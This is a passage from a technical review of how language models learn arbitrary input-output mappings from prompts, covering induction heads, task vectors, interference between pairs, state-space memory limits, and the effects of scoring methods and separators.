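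The induction heads in these models overlapped much more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mainly help a model recognise the possible labels, which seems to contradict the account in which readers pick out the right one. The layout of the prompts probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues' prompts end in a colon after "Sentiment", so a head that matches the colon will find all the earlier labels, whether right or wrong. The readers in Gao and Gao's experiments are the heads that attended more to the matching label than to the others, and a standard induction test doesn't necessarily identify those heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that scored highest on such a test even interfered with the readers.

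The scoring in Li and colleagues' arbitrary mapping task compares only the outputs in use, so a model does not need to recognize which outputs are possible. A model that knew only the possible outputs would score at chance. The task is to choose among them, and an ordinary induction head can do this if the query is the last token.

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, similarly distinguishes knowing the type of task from knowing which output goes with which input. The tasks include letters paired with numbers, which come close to an arbitrary mapping. The evidence is thin, because the error analysis rests on 11 failures and different parts of the paper give opposite figures for the effect of prior knowledge. In eight of the failures, the model gave an output from the wrong demonstration. It never gave the answer it would have given without demonstrations. Kim attributes the eight to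 a bias towards recent items, but the count includes any wrong output from the prompt, recent or not.

### Finding a pair by its place in the list

A model could also find a pair by its position in the list. It could first work out that "business" belongs to the second pair and then copy the second output, without matching the input directly at the moment of copying. Earlier research had found good evidence of this positional mechanism for short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested it on lists of up to 20 groups of familiar words, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", with nine instruction-tuned models of 2 to 72 billion parameters.

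Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the possibilities by moving activations between two prompts. The original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other prompt, Ann is second and loves pie, and the question is what she loves. They took the activations at the end of that prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put them into the original. If the activations contain a position, the model should output the second item in the original list, "jam". If they contain the name "Ann", it should output what Ann loves in the original, "ale". If they contain a pointer to the answer itself, it should output "pie". The researchers call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

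Gemma 2 2B used all three mechanisms. With 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer for the first and last groups, but it explained only about 20% of the answers for groups in the middle. There the positional signal was blurred and often led to a neighbouring group, while the lexical and pointer mechanisms each picked out a single item. The model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group. It needed the pointer when the answer came first, because a transformer reads from left to right and "Tim" can't store anything about the "tea" that follows it. A formula that combined all three mechanisms matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the items as equally likely.

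In an arbitrary mapping, the output follows the input, so the model should rely mostly on the lexical mechanism, which is much the same as induction. Position may be less useful than in these lists, where every name occurs once. A prompt with only two class names repeats each pair many times, so no single position identifies a pair. With 14 names, position may still help for pairs that occur once or twice.

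### Why one vector can't hold the list

In all these accounts, the mapping stays spread out over the prompt, with one entry at each output. Other researchers look for a single activation that summarises the whole task, called a task vector. To get one, they give the model a prompt like "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", save the activation at the last arrow in some layer, and insert it at the arrow of a prompt with no demonstrations, such as "big →". For many familiar tasks, the model then answers about as well as if it had seen the demonstrations. Function vectors are closely related, but are made by adding up the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) suggests that the two kinds of vector capture similar information.

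A task vector has enough room to hold an arbitrary mapping. An activation in LLaMA-2-70B consists of 8,192 numbers, and a mapping for 14 names takes about 210 bits. The difficulty is retrieving the right output for each query.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like one demonstration blended from all the others. If the demonstrations are the vectors $x_i$ with outputs $y_i$, the blend has the input $\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and the output $\bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, with some weights $\beta_i$. They show that such blends arise in simplified transformers without the exponential in the attention formula. One layer of such a model, given the full list and a query $x$, predicts

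$$\hat{y} \propto \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x),$$

so each output counts to the extent that its own input resembles the query. With the task vector alone, it predicts

$$\hat{y} \propto \bar{y}\,(\bar{x} \cdot x) = \sum_i \sum_j \beta_i \beta_j\, y_i\,(x_j \cdot x).$$

The double sum combines every output with every input, including the wrong ones. Blending the inputs and outputs separately removes the pairing between them. The matrix that turns $x$ into $\hat{y}$ has rank one, so $\hat{y}$ is always a multiple of $\bar{y}$.

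Two pairs are enough to see the problem. Let the mapping be a→b and b→a, with $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,1)$. The matrix that swaps them is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank two. Blending the two demonstrations equally gives $\bar{x} = \bar{y} = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The prediction is now $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ for either query, a tie between a and b. Other weights don't produce an exact swap either. A rank-one matrix would have to send a to b and b to a, but its outputs all lie on one line. Dong and colleagues prove that the swap is possible only if $a = b$ or $a = -b$.

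However, choosing the higher-scoring output is easier than producing it exactly. With weights of 1 and −1, the blend becomes $\bar{x} = (1,-1)$ and $\bar{y} = (-1,1)$. The prediction for a is $(-1,1)$, which favours b, and the prediction for b is $(1,-1)$, which favours a. Both answers are right because the query can still change the prediction's sign. But the highest-scoring output is always the one that best matches either $\bar{y}$ or $-\bar{y}$. A rank-one predictor could therefore in principle handle a mapping with two names, but with 14 names and 14 different outputs it can get at most two right.

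This proof is about simplified transformers. A real model processes an inserted vector through many further layers, which could use it in more complicated ways. Dong and colleagues therefore tested Llama 7B on two-way tasks, which combine a familiar mapping with its reverse. For example, the two-way version of changing case maps "a" to "A" and "B" to "b". The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations in the prompt and with a task vector in their place.

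| Task | One way, demonstrations | One way, task vector | Both ways, demonstrations | Both ways, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense and gerund | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |

With upper and lower case, the vector led to the right letter but not reliably to the right case. We would expect this if the vector encoded the two possible kinds of answer but not the rule for choosing between them. The other rows are less clear-cut, because the model also did worse on two-way tasks when the demonstrations were in the prompt. In the version of the paper that appeared at ICLR 2026, Dong and colleagues describe a task vector more cautiously as a "representative demonstration".

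Task vectors did well on two of the two-way tasks, scoring 98% on copying a letter and 73% on antonyms. Dong and colleagues link these results to the exceptions in their proof, with copying as the case $a = b$ and antonyms as the case $a = -b$. A simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is the same instruction for "happy" and for "sad", so the vector only needs to identify the task.

If a fixed vector fails because it doesn't vary with the query, one remedy is to make the inserted vector depend on the query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that this is essential for imitating the effect of demonstrations. Jhingran (2026) took the same approach in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*. A network with 2.6 million parameters took a summary of ten demonstrations and the language model's activations for the query as input,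 and computed the vector to add. The language model was GPT-2, in two sizes, with its weights kept fixed.

With the larger GPT-2, the network's additions gave 68–84% accuracy on adding endings and forming past tenses, close to the 70–89% with demonstrations. On the reverse tasks, such as turning "went" into "go", they gave 78–92%, far above the 13–48% with demonstrations. On antonyms they gave 35%, compared with 80% with demonstrations. Training only on antonyms, with a network twice as wide and twice as much training, made almost no difference. Jhingran concludes that rules, but not arbitrary pairings, can be moved out of the prompt.

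The boundary is less sharp than that. In the smaller GPT-2, the additions reached only 41% on plurals, which mostly follow a rule, against 67% with demonstrations. Antonyms are also not a random mapping. The test used word pairs that were not among the demonstrations, so GPT-2 could only have reached 80% by drawing on antonyms it had learned in training. The network failed to retrieve a list the model already had, which is different from being unable to store a new one.

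Both studies used familiar relations between words, not random tokens. A direct test would be to take a task vector from a prompt with 14 random pairs, insert it into prompts that contain only a class name, and count the correct answers. If the rank argument carries over to real language models, no more than two answers should be correct.

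## Number of pairs, repetitions and interference between pairs

LLaMA-2-70B scored 59.8% with DBpedia's 14 class names and over 92% with two or four class names. But every prompt had 32 demonstrations, so prompts with more pairs also repeated each pair fewer times. Each pair appeared 16 times when there were two pairs, 8 times when there were four, and only about 2.3 times when there were 14.

Some of the 14-name prompts showed the queried pair fewer times than the average suggests. A given name would be missing from $(13/14)^{32}$, or about 9%, of random prompts. If Li and colleagues redrew any prompt that lacked the queried pair, that pair appeared only once in about 25% of prompts and only twice in another 30%. Its last appearance would also be further from the query when there were more names, on average 2 demonstrations before it with two names, 4 with four and 11 with 14.

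Any of these differences could have lowered the DBpedia score. Suppose a model's accuracy depends only on how often a pair is shown: 20% for pairs shown once, 60% for pairs shown twice and 90% for all others. It would get about 63% right with 14 names and 90% with two or four. The three percentages are invented, but they roughly reproduce the real pattern without any effect from the number of pairs.

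### Varying pairs and showings separately

A better design would show every pair the same number of times and choose that number independently of the number of names. The number of demonstrations in the prompt is then the product of the two.

| Names | 1 showing each | 2 showings | 4 showings | 8 showings | 16 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
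| 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |

Each row varies only the showings, and each column varies only the pairs. Li and colleagues' tests lie on or near the diagonal of 32s, where one goes up as the other goes down. (The column with one showing needs care, because in Gao and Gao's experiments models often failed to produce any label when none had repeated.)

Prompt length still changes along every row and column. Adding unrelated text could make all prompts the same length, but this would also test whether the model can ignore that text. Another option is to keep 16 names and a fixed length, and show the queried pair more often and the others less often. In every version, the queried pair should last appear at the same distance from the query.

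The closest published experiment seems to be that of Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1 a list of facts of the form "The person is in the location", then asked yes-or-no questions about those facts and about false ones that recombined the same people and places. Accuracy fell somewhat as the list grew from 32 to 40 facts. Repeating one fact one or four extra times did not significantly reduce accuracy on the others. Overlap between facts mattered more. With 32 facts, accuracy was 99.1% when each person and place occurred in one fact and 91.5% when each occurred in two.

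In a larger version, with 980 facts about made-up objects and places, GPT-4.1 accepted 97–99% of the true facts regardless of how many partners an object had. The share of false facts it accepted rose from 16.9% with one partner to 52.5% with 20. Cao and colleagues conclude that the facts themselves remain available, while false combinations of familiar parts look increasingly true. The result for 20 partners is doubtful because, by their description, each level used 20 objects and 20 places, which allows 400 combinations. With 20 partners per object, all 400 would be true, so no false facts could be built from them. This kind of overlap also can't occur in an arbitrary mapping, where every input has one output.

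### One pair, many times

The smallest possible list has a single pair, which is what Kolling and colleagues used. They wrote the two tokens one after the other without a separator, and left out punctuation, numerals and very common words. They tested six base models, each with its own 204 pairs, 12 in each of 17 bands of similarity. All six models reached 90–100% accuracy.

They split the accuracy curves into phases. In the encoding phase, accuracy rises by more than 3% with each repetition until it is close to its peak. In the consolidation phase, it stays within 3% of the peak. A forgetting phase begins if accuracy drops more than 3% below the average of the previous two measurements.

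| Model | End of encoding | Peak | Start of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% at 3 repetitions | 100% at 30 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% at 4 | 100% at 100 | none |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 96% at 5 | 100% at 150 | none |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% at 6 | 100% at 150 | none |
| Mistral 7B | 96% at 8 | 100% at 600 | 83% at 3,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 87% at 8 | 90% at 30 | 86% at 40 |

The count includes the final token that the model has to complete, so "3 repetitions" means two full pairs and a cue. Llama 2 needed seven full pairs, while the average DBpedia pair appeared 2.3 times. Rarity is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the low DBpedia score. A pair in a list of 32 demonstrations has an advantage over a pair shown alone, because the other pairs help to show that the text follows a pattern.

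The forgetting is odd. Prompt length can't explain it in Llama 2, whose prompt at 40 repetitions is about 80 tokens long, far below its limit of 4,000. Llama 2's drop is also small, at four points, or about eight pairs. Mistral's prompt at 3,000 repetitions is about 6,000 tokens long, which exceeds its original window of 4,000. Kolling and colleagues suspect the cause is the sliding-window attention that lets Mistral read further, but a window of 4,000 tokens would still hold about 2,000 copies of the pair.

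Their main interest was in how the pair's internal representations change. They took the final-layer activations $h_x$ and $h_y$ at the two tokens and compared their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) at repetition $r$ and at the first:

$$\Delta S_r = \cos(h_{x_r}, h_{y_r}) - \cos(h_{x_1}, h_{y_1}).$$

During consolidation, dissimilar tokens became more similar, tokens with a moderate initial similarity of 0.55 to 0.75 moved apart, and very similar tokens hardly changed. Some neuroscientists expect this U-shaped pattern in human memory, where moving apart would help prevent confusion between moderately similar memories.

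Kolling and colleagues then asked whether the rest of the vocabulary affects the change. For a pair $(x, y)$, they put 1,000 random tokens $t$ after $x$ in place of $y$ and defined vocabulary interference as

$$\operatorname{median}_{t}\; \cos\big(h_{y \mid x},\, h_{t \mid x}\big).$$

High vocabulary interference means that the model hardly distinguishes $y$ from other tokens after $x$. The two members of a pair ended up less similar to each other when interference was higher, at every starting level of similarity. This may be because the model has to separate the right partner from many near-equivalents. In Llama 2, the pairs also drifted towards higher interference when forgetting began, though Kolling and colleagues call that explanation speculative.

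Two features of the set-up limit these results. First, many of the highly similar pairs are the same token repeated, such as "hotel hotel" or "bomb bomb", because the search for pairs started from a duplicate and changed it only as much as necessary. The model can complete these pairs by repetition, without forming an association. Second, a final-layer activation mostly encodes the model's prediction of the next token, so a change in $\Delta S$ may reflect changed predictions more than a reorganised memory of the two words.

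Interference here means a loss of accuracy on one pair caused by other pairs in the prompt, so it can't occur in a prompt with only one pair. Vocabulary interference doesn't fit this definition.

### Long lists and changing values

Researchers have studied interference mostly with long prompts. In the original needle-in-a-haystack tests, they hid one fact in unrelated text. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) used lists of random key-value pairs, and several models of the time did worst on pairs in the middle of the list. Mai and Attia (2025) note in *HELM Long Context* that earlier long-context models failed even at finding a single needle. Later benchmarks made the task harder. RULER has 13 tasks, and OpenAI's MRCR puts several nearly identical targets in one conversation.

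These tests make it hard to tell whether a model failed to find the target or confused it with something similar. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tried to test for confusion separately. Their prompts have up to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", and give each key a long series of values, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: seascape". The series for different keys are shuffled together. The model must then give the latest value of every key.

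Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of values per key, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of points. With 46 keys and three values each, medium-sized and large models made no errors. With 400 values each, nearly all the medium-sized models scored zero, while the largest still did fairly well. The first errors were values from just before the latest one. As the series grew, the wrong answers came from further back, and eventually the models often gave values that were nowhere in the prompt. Telling them to forget the earlier values helped very little.

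Repetition has opposite effects in Wang and Sun's task and in an arbitrary mapping task. Suppose an attention head finds $n$ earlier occurrences of "visual art" and attends equally to the value after each. In an arbitrary mapping, all $n$ values are the same token, so their shares of attention add up and more repetitions help. In Wang and Sun's task, the values are different tokens, and the latest gets only $1/n$ of the attention, or 0.25% at 400 values, unless the model also favours the most recent. The decline they found is therefore not evidence against adding more demonstrations of a fixed mapping.

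Wang and Sun also claim that interference is independent of length. To test this, they kept the prompt the same length, with 46 keys and 125 or 350 values for each, and varied how many keys the model had to give the latest values for. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two keys and scored below 5% when it had to report 46. This shows that accuracy can collapse without any change in length, but the competing values in the prompt didn't change either. The model had to keep track of and write out more answers, which is a different burden from having more competing values. They could have made a cleaner comparison between 46 keys with 125 values each and 16 keys with 350 each, since both come to about 5,700 pairs.

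In another experiment, with 20 values per key, they lengthened each value from one word to ten, and every model fell below 40%. An arbitrary mapping with one-token outputs avoids this difficulty.

#### First values and latest values

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models similar prompts with 46 keys and asked for either the first or the latest value of each. With three values per key, average accuracy was 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for first values and 3% for latest values. Average accuracy on first values was still 96% at 50 values per key, then fell to 73% at 100 and 46% at 200.

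People usually have the opposite weakness: new information disturbs their memory of the old more than old information disturbs their memory of the new. Chattaraj and Raj also found that model size accounted for about half of the variation between models on first values and almost none on latest values. Prompt length probably contributed to the decline on both questions. The largest prompts contain 13,800 pairs, which must come to over 50,000 tokens, and the smallest context window among the tested models was 8,000 tokens.

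Their error analysis is the most useful part for an arbitrary mapping because it shows that different keys hardly interfered with each other, even with 46 of them. When a model got the latest value wrong, it gave another value of the same key 56% of the time, no value 42% of the time, and a value belonging to a different key only 0.7% of the time. When it got the first value wrong, it gave a different key's value 0.6% of the time.

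This result can't be applied directly to random tokens. In these prompts, "baroque" can only belong to "visual art", so a model that has lost track of which value went with which key can work it out from the meaning, but a random token gives no clue to its input. Li and colleagues also choose the model's answer from among the outputs in use, so every error in their task is an output that belongs to another input.

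Why do old values keep competing? *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that every earlier entry takes part in every attention computation, with no mechanism to switch selected ones off. Wang and Sun go further and call limited resistance to interference an inherent property of transformers. That seems too strong. A head can give an old entry almost no weight, provided that something marks it as old, and some models evidently manage this. Chattaraj and Raj sum up each model's accuracy over all levels in a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus got 178 for first values and 170 for latest values, whereas OpenAI's o1 got 186 and 22. (Not all of their scores are consistent. GPT-5 has 186 for first values, but its accuracy of 38% at the highest level should have kept it to about 182.)

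#### Where frontier models stand

Scores on long-context tests have risen quickly. In the eight-needle version of MRCR, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must return the response to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) lists scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 on prompts of 512,000 to a million tokens. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3% in that range and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, according to Simon Willison's weblog. Comparisons between developers need some care, because coverage of recent models was so patchy that Mai and Attia set up a common leaderboard.

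A model that can tell eight similar requests apart in half a million tokens is unlikely to run out of capacity with 14 pairs in a short prompt, although similar requests differ from random pairs. Capacity may be more limited when the model must answer without reasoning. In Urrutia and colleagues' letter-matching test, which required an immediate answer, GPT 5.5 found the right item in a list of 300 only half the time.

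### Models with a fixed amount of memory

Attention allows accurate lookup but uses more memory as the prompt grows, because it keeps a key and a value for every token. Recurrent models, including modern state-space models such as Mamba, keep a memory of fixed size and update it as they read. They need less compute and memory on long texts, but every new pair has to share the same space with the old ones.

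Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out what this costs. In their simplified, one-layer Mamba, the memory after $F$ pairs is a table

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{F} v_i k_i^\top,$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors for the input and output of pair $i$. For a query $q$, the model computes

$$Hq = \sum_{i=1}^{F} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q).$$

If the vectors for different inputs are exactly perpendicular, every term except the matching one is zero and the right output comes out clean. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would need vectors with 32,000 entries for that. In shorter vectors, different inputs overlap a little, so each of the other pairs adds some noise to the answer. Here the pairs literally interfere. (Dong and colleagues' simplified transformers use the same sum. Ordinary attention puts its scores through an exponential, which makes weak matches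 much weaker.)

The model has to bring a pair's input and output together before it can store the pair. A short convolution does this by combining each token with the one before it, as a previous-token head does in a transformer. When Koren and colleagues removed the convolution, the simplified model failed completely.

For a memory of $N \times D$ numbers and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they derive an approximate chance of a correct answer to a single query:

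$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. With $V = 1{,}024$, $N = 16$ and $D = 64$, the formula gives these values:

| Pairs in the prompt | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 8 | over 99% |
| 16 | 97% |
| 32 | 81% |
| 64 | 44% |
| 128 | 15% |

Accuracy therefore falls steeply once the list exceeds the memory's capacity. Trained models followed the predicted curve closely. Koren and colleagues reported the best of several training runs for each setting, so the curve describes what a memory of a given size can hold, not what training usually achieves. A full Mamba did somewhat better and followed a curve of the same shape, but they fitted a constant in that curve by hand.

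They also prove that, for any model with a fixed memory, reliable lookup requires a memory size proportional to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The same rule applies to a transformer, but its memory grows automatically with the prompt. Short lists need little memory, since the 210 bits of a 14-name mapping would fit in 14 numbers of 16 bits each. The limit matters for hundreds or thousands of pairs. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy fell at every size as the number of facts grew, and the model with the largest memory kept the most.

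A model with enough memory may still not learn to use it. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the gate, a component that shrinks the old contents of the memory at every step. If the gate is strong, a pair from early in the list has almost faded by the time the query arrives. Looking up pairs then helps little during training, and the model more easily learns to store common answers in its weights.

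They tested this with lists of up to 512 pairs from a fixed dictionary. Each key and each value was eight tokens long, and each value token had a 10% chance of being changed in a given prompt. A model that had memorised the dictionary would therefore get $0.9^8$, or about 43%, of the values completely right, and could do better only by looking them up in the prompt. When the queries were about the first tenth of the list, models with a weak initial gate learned to look up the values perfectly, while those with a strong initial gate were still at the memorisation level when training ended.

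The gate is useful, though, because fading also removes pairs that would otherwise add noise. Models with a stronger gate did better when the lists were longer than any in training and the queries concerned the last tenth of the list.

Tong and colleagues saw part of this pattern in a practical task where models choose the right software tool from a list in the prompt. Weakening the gate in Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters before fine-tuning made them moderately more accurate and less likely to invent non-existent tools. On lists longer than those in training, all the Mamba models held up better than a transformer with 2 billion parameters, so a fixed memory is not a disadvantage in every test of lookup. Large models that use fixed-memory layers, including Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3, still keep some attention layers for retrieval.

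## How prompt format and scoring change the result

A model's score on an arbitrary mapping task depends partly on how the researcher formats the list and scores the answer. Restricted scoring compares the probabilities of the listed outputs and takes the most probable one as the answer, as Li and colleagues did. Free scoring lets the model generate any text and checks whether it matches the right output. If the output is one token and the model always writes its most probable token (greedy decoding), free scoring counts the answer as correct only when the right token is the most probable in the entire vocabulary.

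The two rules can give different results for the same probabilities. For example, a prompt might pair "business" with "seven", "sports" with "because", "world" with "green" and "science" with "window", with "science" as the query.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| line break | 0.38 |
| science | 0.20 |
| window (the right output) | 0.15 |
| seven | 0.06 |
| because | 0.05 |
| green | 0.04 |
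| all other tokens together | 0.12 |

Under restricted scoring, which compares only the four outputs, the model is right because "window" has 0.15 of their combined 0.30 probability. Under free scoring, which considers the whole vocabulary, it writes a line break and is wrong. With one-token outputs, a model can't be right under free scoring but wrong under restricted scoring, because if the correct token is the most probable in the vocabulary, it is also the most probable of the four outputs. Free accuracy therefore never exceeds restricted accuracy on the same prompts. The gap between them is the share of queries on which the model ranked the correct output above the other three but would have written something else.

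A model can score 100% under restricted scoring even if it would never write any of the outputs, as long as it gives the correct one the highest probability among them. This is acceptable for testing whether the model has learned the pairing, but not for testing whether it can do the task.

Restricted scoring also rewards guessing, because a blind guess among $k$ outputs is right one time in $k$. If a model looks up the answer on a share $s$ of queries and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

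$$s + \frac{1-s}{k}.$$

A model that succeeds at lookup 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the $k$ listed outputs at random, would score 90% with two outputs, 85% with four and 81% with 14. Under free scoring, a random guess from 32,000 tokens is almost never right, but a model that copies a listed output at random is still right one time in $k$.

### Free scoring on random strings

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *ICLEval*, used free scoring on a task close to an arbitrary mapping. Their Dictionary Search test lists random strings such as "71df7d", each followed by a value, then ends with one of the strings, and the model must write out that string's value exactly. Some of the strings are deliberately similar, and accuracy fell as the number of similar strings grew.

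When the models were wrong, they either gave a value that belonged to another string or wrote something that wasn't in the list. Restricted scoring would hide the second kind of error, because it would still select one of the listed values, which might be the right one.

LLaMA-2-70B, which scored 59.8% on the DBpedia names, scored 43% on this test, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 45%. LLaMA 3 scored 87% with 8 billion parameters and 91% with 70 billion. The 43% and the 59.8% aren't comparable, because the keys and values here differ too much from Li and colleagues' single tokens. But LLaMA 3's higher scores are another reason not to treat LLaMA 2's scores as a limit of language models. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) reports 87%, 92% and 66% for three models on the same test, and its method for improving in-context learning didn't change any of the three scores.

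Researchers often can't choose how to score commercial models. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, scored open models by probability but had to score GPT-4o by what it wrote, because they couldn't get the probabilities they needed. The standard software kept the whole first line of each GPT-4o response, so a reply such as "The answer is B" would not match "B", and they had to write a new filter. Differences between old open models and new commercial ones can therefore come partly from how they were scored.

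### Preference for frequent and recent outputs

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) described three biases in few-shot classification. Models favour labels that occur often in the prompt, labels near its end, and tokens that were common in training. The last bias also affects random outputs, as discussed earlier. *Batch Calibration* (2023) and *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) still start from these biases.

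An arbitrary mapping task easily produces uneven lists of examples. Li and colleagues describe their classification datasets as largely balanced, but a random sample of 32 examples is often uneven. With two equally common names, one appears at least 19 times in 38% of prompts.

A pair that appears more often is also easier to look up, so it is easy to overestimate the resulting bias. The model's errors help to separate the two effects. Suppose "business seven" appears 14 times in a prompt and the other three pairs appear six times each. If the model is biased towards frequent outputs, its wrong answers to "science" will mostly be "seven". If it is only better at looking up "business", those wrong answers should be spread more evenly over "seven", "because" and "green".

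Showing every pair the same number of times removes the frequency bias from the prompt, but the queries need balancing too. If one of two outputs appears in 24 of the 32 demonstrations and is the correct answer to three quarters of the queries, a model that always gives that output scores 75% without having learned the pairing.

Shuffling the same demonstrations several times and asking the same query after each shuffle tests whether order affects the answer. The mapping stays the same, so any change in the answer must come from the order. Shuffling also removes accidental patterns. If "positive" and "negative" strictly alternate and the correct answer comes next in the alternation, a model can get it right by continuing the pattern.

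The direction of the recency effect is hard to predict because some attention heads promote recent labels while others suppress the latest one. With 14 names and no other preference among the outputs, a wrong answer should match the last output shown about one time in 13, excluding prompts that end with the queried pair. A much higher share suggests a recency bias, and a much lower one suggests suppression of the latest output.

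A more direct method is to ask about something that has no answer. *Calibrate Before Use* kept the demonstrations and replaced the query with a text without content, such as "N/A". *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) used random words from the dataset instead and averaged over $M$ such texts:

$$\bar P(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P\big(y \mid \text{random text}_j, C\big),$$

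where $C$ is the rest of the prompt and $y$ a label. The result estimates how much the model favours each label regardless of the input, and one can divide the model's real predictions by it.

In an arbitrary mapping task, the random texts could be words that aren't in the list. Say the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.30 and "window" 0.20 when the query is "science", but when the query is an unlisted word, it gives "seven" 0.40 and "window" 0.05 on average. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.75 for "seven" and 4 for "window", so the model learned the right pairing from the list even though its raw answer was wrong. It makes sense to report both the corrected and raw scores, because a user of the model would still have received "seven".

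The correction depends on the demonstrations, so every new list needs its own estimate. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* warns that this can require a prohibitive amount of computation when each query has its own demonstrations. For lists of 32 short pairs, the amount should be manageable.

### Separators

Su and colleagues found that the character between demonstrations can determine whether lookup works at all. They tried 30 separators, such as commas, hash signs and line breaks, and left the questions and examples unchanged. On *ICLEval*'s dictionary task, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator.

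They also gave models a 77-class dataset of banking questions with labels such as "class_00" in place of the real ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored as low as 20% when a space separated the examples and as high as 80% when a line break did. A researcher who chose the space might have concluded that the model can hardly learn arbitrary labels.

Researchers scored how much each key in the dictionary task mattered to the answer. The right key's score relative to the others was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces, which fits the idea that a clear separator helps the model find the right entry. Line breaks are also by far the most common of the separators they counted in one public set of instruction-tuning data, so models have had the most practice with them.

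Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to the choice of separator. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the gap between the best and worst separators was 29 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 40 points with 70 billion. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ranged from 33% to 79%, although the filter used to recognise its answers may account for some of that range.

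Not every model is this sensitive to the separator. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama on ordinary instruction data, its MMLU scores with the 30 separators were within about one point of each other. They conclude that fine-tuning with varied separators doesn't help, but this model's scores already varied so little that there was almost nothing to improve.

One easy remedy is to state in the prompt which character separates the examples. On the common-sense test, this raised the average score over all separators from 30% to 58% for the smaller Llama and from 52% to 78% for the larger.

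Li and colleagues used one layout throughout. Their separator may have shifted the averages and suited some output tokens better than others.

Other material in the prompt may also draw attention away from the list. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Structural Attention Tax*, added facts to prompts for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Facts written as structured triples drew two to three times as much attention per token as ordinary sentences, and attention to the demonstrations fell by up to 42%, whether or not the facts were relevant. Most of the changes in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance, so this effect matters less than the separator.

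### Spaces and token boundaries

To a language model, "seven" and " seven" with a space in front are usually different tokens. If the demonstrations contain one and the scorer checks the probability of the other, the model may appear to have failed even if it learned the mapping.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured a version of this problem in 15 models. Many multiple-choice tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Some researchers put the space after the colon in the prompt and score "D", while others leave it out and score " D". On MMLU, scoring the letter together with the space gave higher accuracy in every model, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, which moved Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On HellaSwag, Qwen gained more than 11 points.

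Demonstrations don't solve the problem. Llama 3.1 8B still showed a difference of 1.9 points on MMLU with five worked examples that treated the space the same way as the final answer. The paper recommends scoring the letter together with its space.

Some randomly chosen output tokens are word fragments, which can merge with the input when the prompt is written as text. For example, if the input "village" is paired with the output "s" and nothing separates them, the tokenizer may encode "villages" as a single token, so the prompt no longer contains separate input and output tokens. Researchers can avoid this by building the prompt directly from token numbers. For a commercial model that accepts only text, it is safer to use whole words with a visible separator between them.

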